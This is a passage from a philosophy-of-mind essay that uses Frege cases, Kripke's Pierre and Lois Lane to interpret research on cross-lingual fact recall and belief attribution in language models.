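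The longer process seems the better choice for identifying a Frege case. The test for a difference of sense applies to someone who is rational and reflective, and we don't decide what people believe by how they answer in the first half-second. On this view, a model that succeeds after a sentence of reasoning is no more in a Frege case than a person who needs a moment to remember her boss's wife's name. By contrast, a model that had never learned that Twain is Clemens could reason at any length and still not apply to Clemens what it had learned about Twain, unless it could infer this from other facts.

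Strictly speaking, Russ and Hay fail the first check, as Daphne Barrington does, because they don't exist. The questions about Prince and City 50337 don't have this problem.

Coordination can't consist in one more belief, as we saw with Fred, and the silent failures of a fine-tuned model are an example. The model stores "Russ's spouse is Hay" as one more fact, but during a silent pass it doesn't use that fact to apply its information about Hay to Russ's spouse. Shi's extra penalty changes the representations themselves, and the model can then use the information. City 50337 shows that a model can reach much the same result without any sentence that states the identity.

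The experiments don't settle whether coordination belongs to content. Shi's method worked by removing a difference between two patterns of activity. A Fregean could say that "her country" and "Japan" presented one country in two ways until the method removed that difference. But the method didn't need to change the properties that either pattern represented the country as having.

The model picks out City 50337 by a description built from distances. This description has wide content, though it may look like a better prospect for narrow content. Imagine a distant planet with exactly the same geography, where an exact duplicate of the model learns from the same numbers. The duplicate also answers "Paris", but its word refers to a city on its own planet. The two models share descriptions such as "the place 11,800 kilometres from Santiago", but "Santiago" also refers to a different city on each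 planet.

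## London and Londres: one fact in two languages

Many places have different names in different languages, so someone who learns two languages separately can end up in a Frege case. Kripke gives the best-known example. Pierre lives in France, speaks only French and has heard that London is beautiful, so he says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London where nobody speaks French, and picks up English from his neighbours without translating. He learns to call the city he lives in "London", and he denies that London is pretty. He still says "Londres est jolie", because he assumes that Londres is a different city.

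### Why Pierre is a puzzle about belief

Two principles that seem obvious lead to conflicting conclusions about whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. The first is the disquotational principle from the Paderewski case, that speakers believe what they sincerely accept. The second is the principle of translation, that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty, because of what he accepts in French, and also that he believes that it is not, because of what he accepts in English.

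Kripke considers four ways to describe him:

- **He believes only that London is not pretty.** Then he must have given up his old belief, but he has not changed his mind about anything.
- **He believes only that London is pretty.** But he uses English just as his neighbours do. If an electric shock wiped out his French, we would say that he believed what they believe, and losing memories can't give anyone a new belief.
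- **He believes neither.** This combines the difficulties of the first two answers.
- **He believes both.** Then he contradicts himself, though he may be a brilliant logician, and no amount of logic would reveal the mistake. What he lacks is information.

The last answer has another odd consequence. Suppose Pierre had said in French that if New York is pretty, then so is London. Together with the belief he expresses in English, that London is not pretty, this implies that New York is not pretty. Yet Pierre would be reasoning badly if he drew that conclusion.

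Philosophers had used similar cases to argue against swapping names for the same thing in reports of belief. Someone who doesn't know that Cicero was Tully may accept "Cicero was bald" and deny "Tully was bald". If we could swap the names, we would have to say that this person has contradictory beliefs. But Pierre's case leads to the same contradiction without any rule about swapping names. Kripke concludes that the rule may not be the cause of the problem, and that our ordinary ways of reporting beliefs fail in such cases.

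We could avoid the puzzle by denying that "London" translates "Londres". Then no English sentence could report what French people believe about London. The same would apply to many ordinary nouns, because Pierre could learn "lapin" from some rabbits and "rabbit" from others, and wonder whether the two groups were the same species.

Another natural reply is that Pierre attaches a different description to each name, such as "the beautiful city I heard about" and "the ugly city I live in". Kripke answers that this does not settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. The puzzle also arises when the descriptions match. Pierre could learn, once in each language, that the city is the capital of England and the site of Buckingham Palace, and still think there are two cities if he thinks "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, each with its own palace. Only descriptions without names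 or words for natural kinds could rule this out, and Kripke sees no convincing reason to think that such descriptions are available. Anyone who identifies narrow content with the descriptions a thinker attaches to a name faces the same problem.

Kripke offers no solution. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that both reports about Pierre are true, but that Pierre believes neither the proposition that London is pretty nor its negation. Kripke warns that fully describing Pierre in other terms, such as by listing the sentences he accepts, does not settle what he believes about London. But we can investigate whether a language model has two unconnected representations of London without first settling what it believes.

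### One question in several wordings

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, based a test for language models on Frege's distinction between sense and reference. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase English questions and translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, then answer both the original and the reworded questions. Since the model wrote the new wording itself, it should have treated the two versions as equivalent. Ohmer and colleagues use "sense" loosely, because a translation may have the same sense as the original by Frege's standard.

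The model was often about equally accurate in every language but gave different answers to the same question. Rewording a question within English also changed its answers. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, its answers to an English question and an English paraphrase agreed 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when it answered the original question twice. Both wordings referred to the same competition, and when the answers differed, it was usually because the model had named some other medallist.

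The model could usually give the same answer when a question was repeated even if it was unsure of that answer, because Ohmer and colleagues used a low temperature. Temperature controls how random the answers are, and their setting of 0.2 in effect raises each probability to the fifth power before the model chooses. If the model gives one athlete a probability of 30% and another 20%, it will choose the first about 7.6 times as often as the second. A slight change of wording could reverse such a narrow preference. The model got fewer than 38% of the downhill questions right in any wording, so many of its answers were probably guesses. When it guessed, it did not have the fact under either wording, so there was no Frege case.

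Poor translation does not explain the inconsistency. Native speakers judged most of the translated instructions correct. On longer tests of reading and reasoning, using only the best translations made no significant difference. Replacing the model's translations with the tests' own made the model less consistent in six of seven comparisons.

Ohmer and colleagues also found that the model usually did better when the language matched the subject. Its accuracy on Dutch writers' birth years, for example, was almost four points higher in Dutch than its average across the languages. This suggests that what a model learns in one language is harder to use in another.

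### Facts found in only one language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. The German Wikipedia, for instance, has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. Goldman and colleagues translated every question into the other 11 languages. They assumed that a model would have seen little about Meister in those languages, which is plausible but hard to check.

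They report two scores. The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the original language and in another. The transfer score counts only the facts that the model knows in the original language, so

transfer score = overall score ÷ accuracy in the original language.

GPT-4o scored 38.8% overall and 67.0% on transfer, which implies that it answered roughly 58% of the questions correctly in their original languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 41.6% and 65.0%. Four smaller open models had transfer scores between 17% and 40%.

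Newer models have better overall scores, but this does not show that the gap between languages has shrunk. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, report 50.9% for GPT-5 and 51.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 would score 50.9% overall if it knew 76% of the facts in their original languages and its transfer score were still 67%. When Goldman and colleagues compared Qwen models of different sizes, the larger ones knew more facts, but the transfer score rose little beyond 14 billion weights.

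Much of the difficulty seems to come from names. Gemini 2.0 Pro could answer in Indonesian every question it could answer in German, but it could answer in Japanese only 23.5% of the questions it could answer in Portuguese. Indonesian is not related to German, but both use the Latin alphabet, so a name like "Tobias Meister" can be spelled the same in both. When Piratla and colleagues put the original names back into translated questions and left the rest in the new language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost.

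Pierre would respond in the same way. If someone asked him in English whether Londres was pretty, he would say yes without knowing that Londres was London. So two unconnected representations would explain the success of the original names just as well as a failure of recall would.

Models do much better when the facts are in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 96.0% with the relevant article in the prompt and 62.3% without it. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on one subject, one in English and one in another language. When only the article in the other language contained the answer, five commercial models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in that language. Three smaller models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

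The results changed when Ki and colleagues altered the English article to contradict the foreign one. Models then tended to give the answer from the article in the question's language. This looks very like Pierre, who judges the city one way in French and the opposite way in English. But the commercial models had used the foreign article when it alone had the answer, so they could connect the names in the two articles. A preference for one source over the other better explains their answers to the altered articles. A librarian who knows that two conflicting guidebooks are both about London might still consult the French one for a French visitor.

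### Where languages meet inside a model

Researchers often use the logit lens to see where a model goes wrong. It applies the model's last step, which turns activity into probabilities for words, to the activity at an earlier layer. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada and applied the logit lens. The middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but the model answered "Toronto", in Chinese.

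Wang and colleagues also found that, in the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the activity for a question and for its translation rose to about 0.8. Part of this similarity could come from the type of question, since any two questions about capitals have something in common. But from about layer 12, the similarity between questions about two different capitals fell, while the similarity between translations of the same question stayed high until about layer 28. The shared activity therefore carried information about which city was the answer. The middle layers did not favour English words in every model. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, they favoured words from several European languages.

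*PolyFact* (2026) gives an example with London. A model was asked a question in Spanish, in which the city is called "Londres". It arrived at "London" in its middle layers but failed to produce "Londres". Further training that rewarded consistent answers made the Spanish name overtake the English one in the later layers.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a small Llama 3.2 model, which answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly across several languages. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer had appeared in English in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues attribute a larger share of errors to the late switch between languages, but they studied different models and looked at errors on questions that the model could answer in English. Some of the errors in the Llama model may involve facts that it had not learned in any language.

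Lu and colleagues then tried to repair both kinds of error. For the first, they averaged the model's activity over many prompts that asked for a translation, and again over many that asked for a fact, and took the difference:

Δ = mean activity when translating − mean activity when recalling.

They added Δ to the activity at layer 21 while the model answered questions. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model correctly translated into the language of the question from 39.6% to 67.7%. For the second kind of error, they used a similar vector derived from prompts with worked examples, which strengthened the model's earlier search for the answer. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

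Each vector was the same for every question, so neither could have supplied the information that Londres is London, or anything else about a particular city. Whatever the model needed to answer the extra questions must already have been in its weights.

### Three explanations

A model that answers correctly in English and wrongly in French could have two unconnected representations of London. It could also have one representation that it uses in both languages, but a faulty route from that representation to the French word. Or it could have stored the fact in a form that is easier to retrieve in English. These explanations make different predictions.

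| Explanation | Can the model translate the name? | Does the right answer appear in the middle layers? | What should help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected representations | No | No | Learning that the names corefer |
| A faulty route out | Yes | Yes | Changing the later layers |
| A fact stored with its language | Yes | No | Switching to that language |

The errors about Ottawa and London are consistent with the faulty route. Δ's success supports this reading, because Δ improved the last step without supplying an identity.

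The third explanation may account for some of the errors where the right answer never appears. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had models reason in another language before answering. On the ECLeKTic questions, accuracy rose by 6 points when models reasoned in the language of the question, by 9 when they switched to English, and by 15 when they first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language. This last method worked slightly better than telling the model which language the fact came from.

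However, choosing a language helped just as much on facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested, raising accuracy by 16 points. So the facts are not simply tied to the one language in which the model learned them. Some languages seem to work better than others for recalling a particular fact, even when the model was probably trained on it in several.

People do this too. Someone who learned her multiplication tables at a French school may switch to French to work out seven times eight, even after years of speaking English, but we would not conclude from this that she has two modes of presentation of the number 56.

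Piratla and colleagues offer evidence against separate stores. They asked models each question ten times in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, confidently gave 1992 when asked in Hindi when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. In other languages its answers varied much more but were centred on about the same year. Piratla and colleagues describe this by giving each possible answer a score z, with

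P(answer i) = exp(αzᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αzⱼ),

where α measures how confident the model is. Suppose the right answer has a score of 2 and two wrong answers have scores of 0. The model gives the right answer 79% of the time if α is 1, and 58% of the time if α is 0.5. It makes more mistakes in the second case, but the right answer still leads. If we asked many times and took the most common answer, we would usually get the right one in both languages. By contrast, if the model had stored a different answer for each language, taking the most common answer would make the languages disagree more reliably.

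The differences between languages shrank when Piratla and colleagues averaged the ten answers. They estimate that about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions fit the first pattern. Pierre fits the second, because he is sure of his opinion in each language and would repeat it every time we asked.

The 90% figure may be too high. For most questions, Piratla and colleagues compared averages of numerical summaries of the answers, and two averages can be close even if few individual answers are correct. A model with only rough information about when Indian sports organisations began might also give years scattered around 1992. The result still counts against the idea that most of the gap comes from firm, conflicting answers in different languages.

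If a model has only one representation of the city and fails only to produce its name, that failure doesn't support narrow content. Recalling a fact more easily in one language than in another doesn't support it either, because the fact may present the city in the same way in both languages.

### What the ability to translate shows

Pierre does not know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Once someone tells him, he will see that he has to give up one of his opinions. The fourth check for a Frege case is whether learning the identity removes the discrepancy. A large commercial model can already translate "London" into French, so its errors about London are unlikely to come from ignorance of the identity.

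If Pierre found in a phrasebook that the French for "London" is "Londres", he could work out that there is only one city. Skill at translating names would therefore be enough for him, even if that skill alone does not show that a model knows this. Diskind and colleagues' experiment suggests that models can use the skill in this way. The instructions were always in the language of the question, and the models had to translate the question, including its names, before they could think about it in another language. When this led to the right answer, the model had supplied the connection between the names from its own weights.

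A stronger objection is that a model may be able to translate a name but not use that ability when it answers a question. Lu and colleagues' model translated 56.1% of the answers correctly when asked to, far more than the 21.3% it could recall. Activity in its late layers also differed between the two tasks, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The model is then like those that could state who Russ's spouse was but could not silently use what they knew about her. It differs from both Pierre, who has not heard that Londres is London, and a person who has fully absorbed that news.

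The argument from translation is weaker for obscure names. A model that can translate "London" may not recognise the Hebrew spelling of a minor German actor's name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) proposes that recall can fail either when a model maps a name into its shared representation or when it turns that representation back into a name. It uses a translation task to test how well models match names across languages. If a model can recall a fact in German but can't match the Hebrew name with the German one, it may be in Pierre's position.

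Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, created conditions in which this is likely. They continued training a small English model on Persian text, after removing every Persian sentence that mentioned any of the people, places and things in their test. The model could have been trained on English text about Albert Einstein, for instance, but never on Persian text that named him. They then tested whether it could choose the right answer from five similar options.

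Of the facts it got right in English, the model got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on the complete Persian text. Of the facts it got wrong in English, it got 24.4% right in Persian, so some knowledge carried over, but not much. Deleting a similar amount of other text barely affected accuracy in Persian, which shows that the loss came from the missing sentences and not from having less Persian text.

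Oji and colleagues also replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the Persian names but none of the relevant facts. The score fell further, to 35.6%. They suggest that the model may have formed a shallow, Persian-specific representation of each name, or that the repetitive sentences harmed its training. In the first case, the model would resemble Pierre, who learned the name "London" from his neighbours without linking it to "Londres".

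The experiment does not show whether the model could translate the names. Researchers could test this by asking it to, and could then add a plain list of English names with their Persian equivalents to the training text. Suppose the model then began to answer questions in Persian that it could previously answer only in English, and a list that paired the names wrongly had no such effect. This would indicate that the model had failed to answer in Persian because it did not know that the two names referred to the same thing, as Pierre does not know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

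## Yuri Gagarin and the first person in space: reports of what others believe

Pierre thinks that London and Londres are two cities. Readers of Kripke's story know that there is only one and that Pierre hasn't realised this, so they understand his Frege case without being in it. Nobody can recognise someone else's Frege case while sharing it. If Pierre met another traveller who took London and Londres for two cities, he would agree with her.

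The experiments described so far tested whether models themselves connect two representations of one thing. A separate question is whether a model can track the beliefs of a person who fails to connect them. A model could do this well and still fail to connect an obscure pen name with the other facts it has about the writer.

### Lois Lane and Clark Kent

Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, but she doesn't know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* uses her to illustrate a difficulty with a rule of classical logic, which lets us swap two terms for the same object:

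1. Superman is Clark Kent.
2. Lois believes that Superman can fly.
3. So Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The rule works for most sentences. If Superman is in Metropolis, so is Clark Kent. But the conclusion about Lois seems false. Philosophers call a sentence frame such as "Lois believes that ..." a referentially opaque context if swapping expressions that refer to the same thing within it can change whether the sentence is true.

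It also matters whose terms a report uses. Clark's mother, who knows his secret, could tell her husband, "Lois believes that our son can fly." She would be right in the sense that Lois believes this of the man who is their son, although Lois wouldn't put it that way. A report is *de dicto* if it gives the belief in the believer's terms, and *de re* if the speaker uses her own terms for the thing the belief is about. "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is false *de dicto* but arguably true *de re*, so a test question about her has to make clear which reading is meant. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) reports that models of that time were unreliable with descriptions that have these two readings. They did worst when the *de re* reading was the right one, often because they added conditions it doesn't have.

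Russellians about belief reports accept the argument about Lois. *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* explains that they must give the two reports about her the same truth value in any single context, because on their view each name contributes only the man it refers to. They therefore have to explain why the conclusion sounds false to most people. In their favour, many people also resist swapping the names in "Clark Kent went into the phone box and Superman came out". That sentence doesn't report anyone's beliefs, so intuitions about swapping names may not be a reliable guide to meaning.

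### Why opacity makes meaning depend on context

Wu and colleagues trained models on logical equations with and without "a = a", and also studied opacity in English. They proved that a compositional language with opaque contexts cannot give every expression a meaning that stays the same in all contexts. They call a language compositional if some function determines the meaning of a sentence from the meanings its parts have in that sentence.

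The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every expression keeps the same meaning, *m*, wherever it occurs. Then

m(Lois believes Superman is a hero)
= f(m(Lois believes), m(Superman), m(is a hero))
= f(m(Lois believes), m(Clark Kent), m(is a hero))
= m(Lois believes Clark Kent is a hero).

We can replace m(Superman) with m(Clark Kent) because the two names have the same meaning on their own. The other steps follow from compositionality. So the two reports mean the same thing, which contradicts the assumption that the context is opaque.

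Frege's view of belief reports fits this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, his argument suggests that words after a verb like "believes" cannot work as they do elsewhere. Frege held that a name in that position refers to its usual sense instead of its usual bearer. Russellians avoid the argument's conclusion by denying that the context is opaque. Another way to avoid it is to say that "Superman" and "Clark Kent" differ in meaning on their own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this option but follow a standard treatment in semantics that doesn't assume such a difference.

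The proof is about languages and does not limit what a model can learn. When Wu and colleagues changed their logical language so that the meanings of T and F depended on context, a probe's accuracy fell by 19 points to 79.9%, still well above chance. GPT-2 could also represent a name differently in a belief report, since it processes "believes" before it reaches "Superman" in "Lois believes that Superman can fly".

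### Name and description in two older models

Wu and colleagues then looked for signs of opacity inside GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, which have 1.5 billion and 340 million weights. Their example of opacity is a woman who wants to meet her neighbor, Yuri Gagarin, for dinner. She dislikes talk of space travel and doesn't know that he has been to space. She would say that she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin, but not that she wants to meet the first person in space. By contrast, anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos, whether or not they know it is official.

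The actual test sentences were about languages, religions and capital cities, and came in pairs that differed only in whether they used a name or a coreferring description. Wu and colleagues labelled a pair equivalent if the swap came under a verb such as "speaks", "starts" or "managed", and non-equivalent if it came under a verb such as "wants", "hopes" or "intends". They used only facts the model could complete itself, such as the name of the official language of Laos, so ignorance of the identity is unlikely to explain the results.

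For each model, Wu and colleagues trained a probe to sort the pairs using the model's internal activity. Both probes scored 100% on simple sentences. But the verb alone determines the answer in those sentences, so a probe could succeed without detecting anything about the swap. They therefore joined two clauses, one with each kind of verb. The table shows how they labelled two changes to the sentence "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin".

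| Changed sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| He speaks the official language of Laos and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin | Equivalent |
| He speaks Lao and she wants to meet the first person in space | Non-equivalent |

Both kinds of verb now appear in every sentence, so a probe has to detect which verb governs the expression that changed. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, against 50% for guessing. The GPT-2 probe classified about 85% of the pairs as equivalent, whatever their true label. Cosine similarities, compared without a probe, also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of verb.

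These failures are weaker evidence than they look because, as with the logical equations, the models may have represented the difference in a form that a simple probe could not use. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on labelled pairs. Accuracy stayed at chance with up to 10,000 examples and approached 100% with many more, though they could not rule out that the models had learned a shortcut.

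The labels are also open to dispute because they count every swap under an attitude verb as a change of meaning. A Russellian about belief reports would reject this for two names, such as "Superman" and "Clark Kent", but could accept it for a name and a description, since "the first person in space" brings in the property of having been first and "Yuri Gagarin" does not. Even then, the label is doubtful if the description is read *de re*. A journalist could truthfully write that the neighbour wants to meet the first person in space and has no idea who he is. Wu and colleagues themselves expect that untrained people would tend to judge such pairs equivalent.

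### Characters who mistake one person for another

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on the models of 2025 or 2026, or to have tested systematically whether they swap coreferring names correctly in belief reports. The closest tests concern theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, but their labels can mislead. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes questions about "identity false beliefs", in which someone is wrong about what a thing is because it looks, sounds or smells like something else. For example, a man who takes a sponge for a rock has one representation of the sponge and is wrong about it, whereas Lois has two representations of one man.

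*UniToMBench* (Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues, 2025) used the ToMBench questions to test a prompt that tells a model to take a character's perspective before answering. The prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.6% to 81.6% on the group of stories that includes mistakes about what a thing is, but lowered it from 89.5% to 79.5% on standard false-belief stories. Models also sometimes answered as if all the characters had the same information. A model that made this error about Lois would answer as if she knew, like the reader, that Clark is Superman.

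A more relevant example came up by accident in *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a LessWrong post that describes rerunning FANToM, a 2023 test of who knows what in a conversation, on 2026 models. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves. Later Nina joins and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question was whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is that he thinks she doesn't, because Nina wasn't there when he explained it. The model answered that he thinks she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

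The post's author thinks this answer is not obviously wrong, and it seems better than the official one. Collin takes two people for one, which is the opposite of Lois's mistake. To describe his mistake, the model had to distinguish Nina from Elena and recognise that Collin did not. The question is also ambiguous in the same way as a question about Lois. Collin would say that Elena knows about the tradition, but he believes it of Nina only *de re*.

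This is one answer, and the test as a whole is not about identity. On its strictest measure, which requires correct answers to every question about a conversation, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3%, and people scored 87.5%. The comparison is rough because the rerun used a fifth of the original material and graded it differently. The recent models were better at choosing between two descriptions of a belief than at listing everyone who knew something, while people did about equally well on both.

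### Familiar stories and new ones

Lois Lane would make a poor test because philosophers have discussed her for decades, so a model's training text almost certainly contains the standard answer. Other well-known stories have the same problem. GPT-4 did better than people on ToMBench's false-belief questions, although its average across all the tasks was ten points lower than theirs. Chen and colleagues attribute the false-belief result to the many similar stories in circulation, which mostly follow one template.

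Changing a familiar story can reveal this kind of dependence. In a standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). When the model he tested had to give Sam's belief about the contents, it still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability and "popcorn" 0%. Current models are much stronger, but a right answer to the original story is still weak evidence that a model has worked out what Sam believes.

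Famous names can make a model less accurate even when the story is unfamiliar. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) asked GPT-4o and two related models to identify the culprits in mystery stories, then replaced the characters' names. Some replacements lowered accuracy, especially widely known names. A model may draw on what it has learned about the famous person, which is irrelevant to the story.

A better test would therefore use invented people. Suppose Ilse buys bread every morning from Oda Brenn and loves the crime novels of M. Tarrow. Oda writes the novels under that name, but Ilse has no idea. Researchers could ask a model three questions:

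- Did Ilse's baker write the novels?
- Would Ilse say that her baker writes novels?
- If Ilse heard that Tarrow was ill, would she worry about her bread?

The right answers are yes, no and no. In another version of the story, Ilse finds a manuscript at the bakery and learns the truth, so all three answers are yes. Without this version, a model could pass by keeping the names apart in every question about what Ilse would say, much like the probes that scored 100% by detecting the verb.

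### Answering about the world instead of the believer

A model that has learned that Clark can fly could wrongly say that Lois believes that Clark can fly, just because it is true. Experiments on belief and knowledge suggest that models do make mistakes of this kind.

Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models for *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In one task, a user states a belief and asks, "Do I believe that?" The right answer is always yes. But when the belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

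Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, investigated the cause with ten open models. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether checking caused the errors, they told the models either to check the claim or not to. The table shows average accuracy on false claims.

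| The user's words | No instruction | Told to check | Told not to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models could therefore have reported the belief in many more cases, but they tended to answer a question about the world instead. Before the extra instructions, "I seriously doubt" was also the only phrase in the table for which the models did better on false claims than on true ones. This fits the explanation, since a model that treats a claim as false will agree that the user should doubt it.

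*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) describes another form of this error. A model learned from the prompt that Sara believes everything Galileo says. It then treated her as knowing that Mars rotates on its axis, although the prompt supported only that she believes it.

Lois may be an easier case than the user in these tests. PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* reports that the 24 models were much better at attributing false beliefs to third parties, such as "James" or "Mary", than to "I". But the user states the belief outright, whereas a model has to infer what Lois would say about Clark from what she doesn't know.

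### Apart for Lois, connected for the model

A formal example shows what a model needs in order to represent someone else's false belief. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a programming language for reasoning about minds. An observer knows that a box contains a pencil, while her friend sees only the label, which says "candy". The program gives the observer one variable and her picture of the friend's belief another:

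contents = pencil
contents′ = candy

It correctly predicts that the friend will guess candy. In a simpler version of the language, a program can predict the friend's guess only by giving the friend access to the observer's own variable, and that program predicts that the friend will guess pencil.

The Lois case requires more than this. The observer and the friend agree that there is one box and disagree about what is in it, but a reader and Lois disagree about how many men there are. The reader needs one representation of the man for herself and two in her picture of Lois's beliefs, one for Superman and one for Clark. She also has to link both to the one man. Without those links, she could list what Lois believes under each name, but could not predict that a bullet fired at Clark will bounce off and astonish Lois.

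A model that follows the story must also keep the two representations apart for Lois while connecting them for itself. The model is not in a Frege case itself, because it has registered that both representations stand for one man. It would share her mistake if it lost that connection, and if it stopped keeping the representations apart for her, it would treat her as knowing that they stand for one man.

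Horowitz's *Mistaken Identity* (2015) describes research on "identity tasks", in which a child has to understand that a character described in two ways is one person. Children's scores on these tasks correlate with their scores on false-belief tests, and some psychologists infer that understanding false beliefs depends on grasping the difference between sense and reference. Horowitz presents evidence that the identity tasks partly measure how children respond to what the experimenter seems to want.

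There is reasonable evidence that models can connect coreferring expressions for themselves when they read a text. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, finds that they do well on standard tests, such as deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but often fail when the context changes slightly. There is less evidence about how models represent other people's beliefs internally. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that altering models' activity changed which beliefs the models attributed to characters. In one story, a barista, Noor, sees a colleague replace the oat milk in her pitcher with almond milk. The model first answered that Noor believed the pitcher still held oat milk, but after the alteration it answered almond milk.

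Nguyen and Salim come closer to showing that a model's reports of what a user believes can change while its judgments of the facts stay much the same. They reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to a claim while it answered. When the claim was false, the model's accuracy at confirming that the user believed it rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging the claim itself fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

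Neither experiment involved a character with two representations of one thing, so there is still no direct evidence that a model can connect two such representations itself while tracking that someone else doesn't. To test this with the story about Ilse, researchers could record a model's activity in the version where she learns the truth and copy parts of it into the version where she doesn't. If the model represents Ilse's beliefs separately, some of these changes should make it answer that Ilse would call her baker a novelist, without changing its answer about who wrote the novels.

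Such a result would not establish narrow content. The model could distinguish Ilse's two ways of thinking of Oda by how she acquired them, one from buying bread and the other from reading books. Both depend on Ilse's surroundings and history.
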